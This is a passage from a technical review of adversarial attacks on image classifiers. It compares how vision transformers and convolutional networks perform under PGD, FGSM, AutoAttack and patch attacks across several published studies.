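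If the curve has leveled off, the attack was not stopped too early, but it may still have missed the best perturbation within the radius. PGD can get stuck at a point where its gradients offer no improvement, even though a better adversarial example exists elsewhere. In an extreme case, *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) attacked a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. PGD left its accuracy at 97.28% after 1, 5 and 10 steps, even at a radius of 64 gray levels, while single-step FGSM cut it to 22.6% at 8 gray levels. The PGD curve was perfectly flat, almost certainly because of a faulty setup.

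The AutoAttack results show that about three quarters of ViT-S/16's apparent robustness at a perturbation size of 0.003 came from the weakness of PGD.

The height of the plateau is also hard to compare between models. Once an image is misclassified, its cross-entropy loss is roughly the lead of the top wrong class over the correct one:

$$-\log p_y \approx \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

Doubling all of a model's scores would roughly double this loss without changing any of the model's decisions. A lower plateau could therefore mean that the transformer resists the attack, that it produces smaller scores, or that PGD is less effective at finding adversarial examples for it.

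The choice of radii weakens the argument further. At 0.01, PGD had already reduced accuracy to 1.0% for ViT-S/16 and 0.1% for ResNet18, so the plotted loss mostly measures how confidently each model misclassifies images. The disputed gap is at 0.001, which the loss plot does not cover. The AutoAttack results are better evidence at that radius, because the gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet grew under its four attacks.

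### Gradients inside self-attention

AutoAttack's scale-free loss corrects for overconfidence at a model's output. A transformer also applies a softmax inside every attention layer, where the same problem can arise. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that these inner softmaxes mask gradients. If $a_i$ is the attention weight given to patch $i$ and $s_j$ is the score of patch $j$ before the softmax, then

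$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. When one score is far above the rest, its weight rounds to 1 and the others to 0, and every one of these derivatives becomes zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the second-largest weight vanishes completely once the two top scores differ by about 100. In a normally trained ViT-B/16, Jain and Dutta found differences in the tens in the first block and in the hundreds in the last.

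Their remedy multiplies the scores in each attention block by a factor, usually below 1, before the softmax. They tested it on a ViT-B/16 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, using 100-step PGD at 8 gray levels. Robust accuracy fell from 61.1% to 59.4% with a factor of 0.01 in every block, and to 58.0% when an optimizer chose the factors. Jain and Dutta's *Supplementary* (2024) reports drops of 2.4 points at 4 gray levels and 7.6 points at 16. Ordinary PGD did not close the gap even with 1,000 steps. This is direct evidence that accuracy under PGD can level off above a transformer's true robust accuracy.

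Rescaling the scores also changes the model, so some of the drop may reflect a slightly weaker model. Clean accuracy fell from 87.43% to 87.31%, and the supplement describes giving the attacker the rescaled model with its factors fixed. Computing the perturbations on the rescaled copy and testing them on the original would show how much of the drop comes from the change in the model.

The reported drops also come from an adversarially trained model, so we cannot tell from them how much ViT-S/16's 48.1% at a radius of 0.001 is overstated. The drops were smaller at smaller radii, so the overstatement may be small there.

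Convolutional networks can have numerical problems of this kind too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradient masking in a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, under PGD and two related attacks that used cross-entropy loss. With the radius set to the full pixel range, an attack can replace the entire image and should reduce accuracy to zero, but one of these attacks left it at 16%. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traced such failures to underflow and rounding. On three small-image datasets, a loss rescaled to limit these errors produced stronger attacks than both cross-entropy and AutoAttack's DLR loss. Weak attacks can therefore inflate the scores of either transformers or convolutional networks, and not necessarily by the same amount.

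Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, identify a different obstacle, which requires no rounding error. Self-attention multiplies the values $XW_V$ by attention weights $A$ that themselves depend on the input $X$. A small change in the input therefore affects the output in two ways:

$$d(AXW_V) = (dA)\,XW_V + A\,(dX)\,W_V.$$

The first term changes where the model attends, and the second changes the content it collects. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, on a natural image, the first term was typically about 20 times smaller than the second in ViT and DeiT models. PGD therefore works mainly through the values, as if the attention weights were almost constant.

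Neglecting this route may be harmless for very small perturbations, because the gradient correctly indicates that attention will hardly move. It matters more when an attacker can make large changes, since attention can then shift abruptly toward the altered region.

### Attacks on a single patch

Lovisotto and colleagues built an attack called Attention-Fool to exploit that weakness. The attacker may set any pixel values within one of the transformer's 16×16-pixel input patches, about 0.5% of a 224×224 image. The attack raises the classification loss and also increases the similarity, before the softmax, between that patch's key and the other patches' queries, so that attention concentrates on the altered patch.

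With the square in the top left corner and 250 steps per image, they obtained these robust accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Model | No attack | PGD with momentum | With the best attention loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | does not apply |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

The ordinary loss alone put both transformers far below the ResNet, so most of the reversal comes from allowing a large local change. The attention loss mattered more for a ViT-B that takes 384×384-pixel images, cutting its robust accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. A random search without gradients left the standard ViT-B with 49.8% robust accuracy. AutoAttack's gradient-free component, Square Attack, also relies on random search, so it may not reliably reveal this type of weakness. Placing the patch in the corner probably favors the ResNet, as Lovisotto and colleagues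 acknowledge, because a patch in the center could harm a convolutional network more.

Fu and colleagues' attack, Patch-Fool, chooses which part of the image to alter. Against a transformer, it picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer. Against a ResNet, it picks the region where the loss has the largest gradients. On 2,500 ImageNet images, altering one patch reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The larger models were much closer, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Adding a loss that increases the model's attention to the patch lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%.

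They then limited how far each pixel in the patch could move, which links these results to the small-radius tests:

| Largest change to a pixel in the patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 gray levels | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32 gray levels | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128 gray levels | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The transformer resists modest changes better than the convolutional network does, but it resists large ones less well. Patch-Fool is therefore consistent with the comparison at 0.001, but it contradicts any general claim that transformers are harder to attack.

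Spreading the changes out also reverses which model is more robust. Fu and colleagues let the attacker change 0.5% of all pixels by any amount. When those pixels had to lie in one patch, DeiT-S kept 7.9% and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When they could lie anywhere in the image, DeiT-S kept 3.6% and ResNet-50 kept 0.2%.

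## Bhojanapalli and colleagues: attacks of one gray level and the role of pretraining data

Shao and colleagues tested each model as its publisher had trained it, so architecture and pretraining data varied together. Bhojanapalli and colleagues at Google could vary the two separately, because the ViT and BiT teams had each trained the same architectures on several datasets and shared the checkpoints. The ViTs have 86M, 307M or 632M parameters, and the BiT-style ResNets have between 23M and 965M. Each model was pretrained on ImageNet-1k (the paper calls it ILSVRC-2012), ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

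This design lets readers follow one architecture across three datasets. They can also compare a ViT and a ResNet trained on the same images, although the two differ in training recipe and usually in size.

### Eight steps of an eighth of a gray level

Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran white-box attacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They left out the 632M-parameter ViT because it takes images of a different size. The attack radius was one gray level, about four times the smallest radius Shao and colleagues used. Bhojanapalli and colleagues converted the radius to each model's own input scale, a step that may have gone wrong for Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16.

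They ran FGSM, and PGD with eight steps of 1/8 of a level. Eight such steps add up to exactly one level, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the allowed range only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If $k$ of the eight steps go the other way, the pixel value ends up at a distance of

$$\frac{|8-2k|}{8}$$

gray levels from where it started. One reversal leaves it at three quarters of a level and two leave it at half. An attack with more steps, or longer ones, can correct an early mistake and still use the whole range. This one cannot, and the paper mentions neither a random starting point nor repeated attempts.

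The short PGD attack still reduced every model's accuracy more than FGSM did. But accuracy under this attack is only a loose upper bound on robustness, and the bound may be looser for one architecture than for the other.

### Results for each pretraining dataset

The appendix gives exact scores for four pairs of models. The table lists each ViT directly above the ResNet that Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared it with. A suffix such as "x3" means the ResNet has three times the usual number of channels. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 use patches of 32×32 pixels.

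| Model | Parameters | PGD, ImageNet-1k | PGD, ImageNet-21k | PGD, JFT-300M | FGSM, ImageNet-1k | FGSM, ImageNet-21k | FGSM, JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86M | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 31.3% | 22.9% |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45M | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 14.7% | 33.5% | 30.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 86M | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 31.5% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207M | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% | 22.1% | 42.2% | 40.0% |
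| ViT-L/16 | 307M | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401M | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% | 23.6% | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 307M | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% | 26.3% | 41.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965M | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 33.3% | 47.2% | 52.7% |

When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, the transformers look more robust than the ResNets. They are more accurate in all four pairs under PGD, by 5.5 to 12.4 points, and in three pairs under FGSM. Size cannot explain this, because the ResNet is the larger model in every pair but the first. Clean accuracy cannot explain it either, because ViT-L/32 was more accurate than ResNet-152x4 under PGD despite classifying fewer images correctly without an attack (71.5% against 80.0%). These models therefore support Shao and colleagues' finding that transformers can be more robust without extra data.

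With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the ResNets do better than the ViTs under FGSM in all four pairs, by 2 to 6 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report the opposite for PGD, but that result comes largely from ViT-L/32, which leads by 10.8 points. In the other pairs, the ViT's advantage is 2.9, 1.8 and −0.2 points, and the standard error of such a difference is around 1.5 points with 1,000 images.

Among models pretrained on JFT-300M, larger ones are mostly more robust. Under FGSM, scores rise with parameter count across both families, except that the 45M ResNet beats both 86M ViTs. Under PGD, the gains stop at around 300M parameters, and the four largest models all score between 17.6% and 19.7%. The ResNets lead by about 3 and 4 points in the two smaller pairs and tie with the ViTs in the two larger ones.

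Averaged over the four pairs, the transformers' lead under PGD shrinks as the pretraining dataset grows, from 9.0 points with ImageNet-1k to 3.8 with ImageNet-21k. With JFT-300M, the transformers trail by 1.7 points.

A stronger attack such as AutoAttack would probably remove most of the remaining 12-point gap at this radius. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack runs, ViT-B/16 led ResNet50-32x4d by only 5.2 points just below one gray level (0.003) and by 0.6 just above it (0.005). The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the checkpoints differ and most of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' models take 384×384-pixel images, which give an attacker nearly three times as many pixel values to change as 224×224-pixel images do.

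### The patch-embedding explanation for FGSM

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the ResNet's accuracy dropped more than the ViT's when the attack changed from FGSM to PGD. The exception is ResNet-101x1 with ImageNet-1k, whose accuracy was already only 14.7% under FGSM and so could not drop much further. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the ViT's first layer makes a single gradient step unusually effective.

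That layer is the linear map from patches to vectors. Write $p$ for the pixel values of a patch, $E$ for the map, and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the resulting vector $Ep$. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then

$$\nabla_p L = E^\top g.$$

A single vector $g$ thus sets the direction for all 768 values of a 16×16 patch, so FGSM's one step produces a pattern coordinated across the whole patch. Because the map is linear, the patch's vector changes exactly as the gradient predicts. A ResNet starts with smaller, overlapping filters and puts nonlinear functions between its layers, so a gradient computed at the original image is less useful for finding a coordinated change. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step and can build up such a pattern, which would explain why the ResNets' advantage shrinks or disappears.

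The perturbations are consistent with this account. Those against ViTs line up with the borders between patches, while those against ResNets have little spatial structure.

If a large linear patch layer helps FGSM, FGSM should come closer to PGD on models with 32×32 patches than on those with 16×16 patches. It does in all six comparisons the table allows, though in two of them by only 0.2 points. The clearest case is ViT-L with ImageNet-21k, where PGD lowered the score by 24.3 points more than FGSM did with small patches and 16.9 points more with large ones. But an eight-step PGD that works poorly against transformers would produce a similar pattern. Running a longer PGD on a ViT whose patch layer has been replaced by a few small convolutions would help separate the two explanations.

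### How later papers cite the study

Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that ResNets withstand FGSM better than ViTs do and that the difference "disappears" under PGD, the stronger attack. That is a fair summary for models pretrained on the two larger datasets, but it omits the transformers' lead when the models were pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

Later papers have cited the study as evidence that transformers are more robust. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu and colleagues list it among earlier observations that ViTs are consistently more robust than convolutional networks of comparable complexity. But the ResNet did better under FGSM in 9 of the 12 pairs, and with JFT-300M pretraining the ViTs had no clear lead under either attack. *MIMIR* (2023), a paper on adversarial training for ViTs, summarizes the study more accurately, saying that ResNets are more robust under FGSM and transformers under PGD at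 the same model size. This matches the ImageNet-21k results but not the other two sets, and the models in each pair differed in size.

Part of the confusion may come from the abstract, where "at least as robust" refers to a broad range of perturbations. Most of the support for that phrase comes from tests without an attacker, mainly ImageNet-C, a set of test images with noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage at five levels of severity. Nobody chooses this damage to fool a particular model, so the test measures average behavior rather than the worst case that an adversarial attack searches for.

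With more pretraining data, ViT-L/16 overtook ResNet-101x3 on corrupted images but lost its lead under PGD. On corrupted images, the ViT was 4 points behind with ImageNet-1k (49.3% against 53.4%) and 7 points ahead with JFT-300M (76.1% against 69.2%). Under PGD, it went from 5.7 points ahead to a tie. The 2026 review *In Transformer We Trust?* similarly reports that ViTs often cope better than convolutional networks with natural corruptions but are just as vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

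Two other tests in the study are easy to mistake for the kind of attack discussed here. ImageNet-A contains "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that this selection may make the set harder for ResNets. They also ran a spatial attack that tries 2,511 combinations of small shifts and rotations on each image and succeeds if any of them makes the model misclassify it. Against this attack, ViTs with 16×16 patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, and those with 32×32 patches were less robust.

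### Does more pretraining data make a model harder to attack?

Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness to adversarial perturbations. Shao and colleagues report that it does not.

The Google results support the first claim for ResNets only. All four ResNets scored higher under PGD with either of the larger datasets than with ImageNet-1k. Among the transformers, ViT-L/16 improved steadily, while ViT-L/32 improved with ImageNet-21k and then lost most of the gain with JFT-300M. Both Base models got worse with each larger dataset. ViT-B/16's accuracy under PGD fell from 14.3% to 5.4%, even though its clean accuracy rose from 77.8% to 85.6%.

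Shao and colleagues based their claim on a comparison of two convolutional networks that were pretrained on very large datasets with two that were not. The table gives the networks' scores at a radius of 0.001.

| Model | Images used for pretraining | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | none | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | none | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
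| ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl | 100M | 80.3% | 23.0% | 6.5% |
| ResNet50-swsl | 940M | 81.2% | 24.7% | 8.1% |

ResNet50-32x4d and ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl are the most closely matched pair, with the same size and very probably the same architecture. ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl, which was trained on extra data, scored 6.7 points lower under AutoAttack, about five times the standard error. Taken at face value, this means pretraining reduced robustness, which is a stronger result than Shao and colleagues claimed.

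But the networks given extra images were also trained differently. The suffixes "ssl" and "swsl" stand for semi-supervised and semi-weakly supervised learning, in which a larger network labels a huge collection of images and the smaller network learns from those labels before fine-tuning. The lower scores could come from that procedure rather than the number of images. Shao and colleagues also used these convolutional networks to argue that pretraining does not help transformers, but the Google results give reason to doubt that data affects both architectures in the same way. Their own ViT-B/16 checkpoints cannot isolate the effect of data, because they also differ in training recipe.

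The Google comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining, since the same team trained each architecture on all three datasets. But the datasets differ in number of classes and label quality as well as size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tuned weight decay, dropout and label smoothing to maximize ViT's accuracy on the smaller datasets, and these settings can themselves affect robustness. Each combination has only one checkpoint, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs. Pretraining can also change a model's confidence, which affects how well a cross-entropy attack works.

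Model size may account for some of the disagreement. Going from ImageNet-21k to JFT-300M lowered the PGD scores of the three smallest models in the table and raised or maintained those of the larger ones, except ViT-L/32. Shao and colleagues' pretrained networks have only about 25M parameters, so they may be too small to benefit from very large datasets. Size cannot be the full explanation, though, because even the 45M-parameter ResNet scored higher with JFT-300M than with ImageNet-1k.

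### Later evidence on pretraining

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 ImageNet models, including several architectures with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. They searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, rather than fixing a radius, and plotted accuracy against radius. Among undefended models, pretraining raised adversarial robustness for ViT and ConvNeXt but lowered it for Swin. Its effect on natural robustness was more uniform. Average accuracy over ten test sets without an attacker rose from 35.8% to 51.9% for ViT-B and from 49.3% to 55.7% for the Base-size ConvNeXt. They also used released checkpoints for pretraining, so the recipes may differ.

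A 2025 study shows how easily model size can pass for an effect of data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with between 1.2 million and 22 billion training images. At first sight, ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points. But larger models usually get more data (the correlation in their sample was 0.59), and when they fitted both factors together, the result was

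$$\text{ASR} = -0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 137.67,$$

where ASR is the attack success rate in percent. Ten times as much data is then worth less than half a point, and ten times as many parameters about 12.5 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same architectures with every dataset.

The finding does not carry over directly to PGD or AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues' "attacks" were color changes, overlaid geometric patterns, corruptions and style changes, none of which uses the model's gradients. They left gradient-based attacks to future work.

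DINOv2 is a family of ViTs trained on 142 million curated images without labels. Its largest member had the lowest attack success rate in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, 10.3%, but the family does badly under white-box attack. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that the small DINOv2 model coped well with blur, compression and grayscale conversion, but that a plain PGD attack ruined its performance on every measure. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2 as extremely vulnerable, even to attacks that only disrupt its internal features and ignore the task. Neither result comes from a comparison with the same model trained on less data, so pretraining may still provide a modest benefit. But the results show that training on 142 million images is not enough to make an undefended transformer robust.

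The way a model learns from its images matters as well as their number. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight undefended ResNet-50s trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, one with labels and seven with self-supervised objectives, which use none. Averaged over several attacks, accuracy ranged from 32.1% to 40.5%. MoCoV3, which learns to match different views of the same image, scored highest. The supervised model scored 34.5% and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored 34.2%. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) likewise states that DINO's training gives no more protection from adversarial examples than ordinary supervision.

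Çağatan and colleagues also compared ResNets and ViTs trained with the same self-supervised objective. The ViT was more robust than the ResNet with DINO but less robust with MoCoV3, so the effect of architecture depended on the training objective. In their tests on other image datasets, fine-tuning the whole network considerably narrowed the gap between self-supervised and supervised models. Both 2021 studies attacked models after fine-tuning, which may have hidden part of any difference due to pretraining.

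## Mahmood and colleagues: six white-box attacks at a large radius

Mahmood and colleagues found that a vision transformer gives no extra security against an attacker who has its weights. They allowed much larger changes than Shao and colleagues or Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who tested changes of a quarter to two and a half gray levels. Mahmood and colleagues used a radius of 0.031 (7.9 gray levels) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes, and 0.062 (15.8 gray levels) on ImageNet.

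Mahmood and colleagues compared ViTs, BiT-M models and ordinary ResNets, testing eight models on each CIFAR dataset and seven on ImageNet. The ViTs and BiT-M models shared the same pretraining data, ImageNet-21k. For each attack, they used 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly, so every model had 100% accuracy before the attack.

### The attacks and their settings

The six attacks are FGSM, PGD, MIM, C&W, BPDA and APGD. Mahmood and colleagues use the cross-entropy version of APGD, which is one of the four parts of AutoAttack.

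The momentum iterative method, MIM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It works like PGD but steps along a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Momentum keeps a running total of gradients from earlier steps, which smooths out erratic gradients and can carry the search past a poor local maximum. It mainly helps transfer attacks. In Dong and colleagues' white-box tests on four convolutional networks, momentum changed the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

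The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Its loss compares the model's raw class scores instead of its probabilities, so overconfidence in the model cannot stall the attack as it can stall one that uses cross-entropy. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* lists a fixed step size and 30 steps, which suggests a PGD-style search with the C&W loss rather than the original search for the smallest change.

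Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real network forward but replaces a problematic layer with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced it for defenses whose gradients are missing or wrong, and notes in a footnote that it can also give more useful gradients on a network that is already differentiable.

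PGD took 20 steps, each a twentieth of the radius, so it had as little room to correct an early step in the wrong direction as Bhojanapalli and colleagues' eight-step attack.

### Results

On ImageNet, four of the six attacks succeeded on every image against every model.

| ImageNet model | Type | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | BPDA | PGD, MIM, C&W and APGD (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 80.3% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
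| ViT-L/16, 224 pixels | transformer | 82.0% | 27.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 512 pixels | transformer | 85.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | convolutional | 79.9% | 28.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | convolutional | 85.3% | 60.9% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 74.5% | 11.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 77.0% | 18.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, some transformers kept a few images under PGD and MIM.

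| CIFAR-10 model | Type | FGSM | BPDA | PGD | MIM | C&W and APGD (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 37.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 39.5% | 20.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 56.3% | 28.7% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT-R50 | hybrid | 40.8% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | convolutional | 66.0% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
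| BiT-M-R101x3 | convolutional | 85.2% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-56 | convolutional | 23.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | convolutional | 29.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ViT-L/16 classified 59 images correctly under MIM (5.9%), too many to attribute to chance, but APGD and C&W succeeded on all of them, so its lead came from weak attacks. The PGD scores may also vary between training runs. Elsewhere in the supplement, Mahmood and colleagues list a second undefended ResNet-164 with slightly different accuracy without an attack (93.2% against 93.8%). It kept 3.0% under PGD, more than any of the transformers. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with ViT-L/16 at 1.6% under PGD and 4.7% under MIM, and every model at zero under C&W and APGD.

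### A ranking based on FGSM alone

If the team had run only FGSM, a convolutional network would have come out well ahead. BiT-M-R152x4 kept 60.9% accuracy on ImageNet, about twice that of the best transformer, and BiT-M-R101x3 kept 85.2% on CIFAR-10. If the team had also left out the BiT models, it would have reached the opposite conclusion, because every transformer beat both ordinary ResNets on both datasets.

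The FGSM scores are weak evidence about architecture. BiT-M-R50x1 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional and about the same size, yet their ImageNet scores differ by 17 points. BiT-M-R50x1 scores within a point of the 224-pixel ViT-L/16, which has a different architecture and a very different size.

FGSM's single step is least reliable at a large radius, as Dong and colleagues point out, and a comparison with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results suggests that it was unreliable here. At one gray level, FGSM reduced the accuracy of their ResNet-152x4, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, to 47.2%. At nearly 16 gray levels, BiT-M-R152x4 still correctly classified 60.9% of the images it had got right before the attack, or about 52% of all images. The two checkpoints may differ, but a larger radius only adds to the attacker's options, so a sound attack should have lowered accuracy much further. In the same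 comparison, ViT-L/16's accuracy fell from 40.5% to between 23% and 25%. FGSM seems to have overshot far more on the wide convolutional network than on the transformer.

BiT-M-R101x3's FGSM score on CIFAR-100 looks like an error. The model scored 85.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2% on CIFAR-100, while the smaller BiT model scored 66.0% and 36.0%. When the team computed the FGSM images on a separately trained copy of BiT-M-R101x3, the CIFAR-100 score was 67.0%. For the other pretrained models, using a separately trained copy changed the FGSM score by less than 10 points.

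In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warned against relying on FGSM alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test. Mahmood and colleagues ran stronger attacks and based their conclusion on those.

### BPDA as a check for gradient masking

BPDA did worse than PGD against every model, transformer or convolutional. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 kept 28.7% accuracy under BPDA and 1.2% under PGD. If gradient masking had been protecting the transformers from PGD, BPDA should have succeeded on images where PGD failed.

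This is weak evidence about self-attention. The supplement lists 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.5 for BPDA, but not which layer the team replaced or what they replaced it with. A poor replacement would produce poor gradients, and the attack would fail whether or not the original layer masked gradients. The team also argues that every operation in a transformer has a derivative. That rules out missing gradients, but not the vanishing gradients that Jain and Dutta later found inside attention layers.

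The zeros are much better evidence, because masking cannot have inflated a score of 0%. For the same reason, we cannot use the check to determine whether masking inflates transformers' scores at small radii, where they are well above zero.

The team also ran RayS, an attack that uses no gradients and sees only the label the model outputs. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet models that take 224-pixel images to between 1.6% and 3.3%, with no clear difference between architectures. The supplement lists 25.9% for another ViT-L/16, presumably the 512-pixel version, whose images have about five times as many pixels to search. On CIFAR-10, the four models with self-attention kept between 8.2% and 22.9% accuracy, and the convolutional networks kept at most 3.7%. Transformers may therefore be harder to break for an attacker with limited queries and no access to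 gradients. RayS never lowered accuracy further than APGD did, so its results show no sign of gradient masking either.

### Scores of zero cannot rank the models

A better attack might lower a positive score, but it cannot lower a score of zero, which means that the attacker already has an adversarial example for every image. None of the 1,000 images survived, so the share of images that would survive the same attack is very probably below 0.3%. Mahmood and colleagues' conclusion about security is therefore very well supported for the models they tested.

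It is consistent with the results of Shao and colleagues, whose transformers led at radii between 0.001 and 0.005, which are 12 to 62 times smaller than 0.062. Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack runs had already brought both ViT-S/16 and the ResNet to 0% at a radius of 0.01, and a model that scores zero at one radius must score zero at every larger one. The zeros for similar models at 0.062 were therefore predictable. On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues added evidence that much larger models, including a 928M-parameter BiT, also fail at 0.062.

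Their experiment shows that a transformer's architecture does not provide useful protection against a white-box attacker. It does not establish whether fooling one architecture takes a larger change to the image than fooling the other, because the attacks were allowed far larger changes than they needed against both.

### Which radius is informative?

The usual radii are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Mahmood and colleagues used the standard radius for CIFAR, rounded down to 0.031, but their ImageNet radius was about four times the standard.

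The main argument for standard radii is security, since an attacker who can change pixels by four gray levels unnoticed has no reason to stop at a quarter of a level. Changes of several levels are also more likely to survive rounding to whole pixel values, which *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) found can make an adversarial example harmless. For that reason, the paper that introduced C&W reports success only after rounding. Standard radii also allow direct comparison with adversarially trained models, which someone choosing a defense needs.

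Small radii are better for measuring how architecture affects robustness. Undefended models differ in robustness only at radii where some still classify attacked images correctly, which on ImageNet means roughly one gray level or less. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between stopping a real attacker and measuring progress in machine learning, and say the test should depend on the aim.

Many ImageNet classes are very similar. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives the example of a German shepherd that a model labels as a Doberman. All of Mahmood and colleagues' attacks count any wrong label as a success, as does ordinary robust accuracy, so a small-radius score may partly reflect how firmly a model distinguishes similar dog breeds.

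Researchers can avoid choosing a single radius by testing many. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against radius until the attack succeeds on every image, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) similarly argues for curves over single scores. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank ten adversarially trained ImageNet models at a range of radii, and every model moved by at least two places as the radius changed. They found only one pair that swapped order beyond 4/255, so most of the reordering probably happens at smaller radii.

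The area under such a curve has a simple meaning. If $d_i$ is the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ for an image it already gets wrong, and $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is robust accuracy at radius ε, then

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

The area is the average change an attacker needs. The median change is easier to estimate from published scores because it is the radius at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. Interpolating Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack results gives a median of about 0.24 gray levels for ViT-S/16 and 0.11 for the ResNet. Four of the ten models in Scionis and colleagues' study still classify between 51% and 54% of images correctly at 4 gray levels, so their medians are slightly above 4. On this rough comparison, switching from the ResNet to the transformer doubles the change an attacker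 needs, while adversarial training multiplies it by more than 15.

### Adversarially trained transformers

Results at a large radius become informative once models have been trained to withstand it. Mahmood and colleagues trained three ViTs and a ResNet-164 with friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples than the usual method. It stops the training attack τ steps after the model first makes a mistake, so a larger τ means harder examples. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.031. Robust accuracy is measured under APGD, the strongest of the six attacks on these models.

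| Model | Clean, τ = 1 | APGD, τ = 1 | Clean, τ = 10 | APGD, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 93.2% | 5.9% | 78.9% | 29.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.8% | 13.7% | 73.3% | 33.7% |
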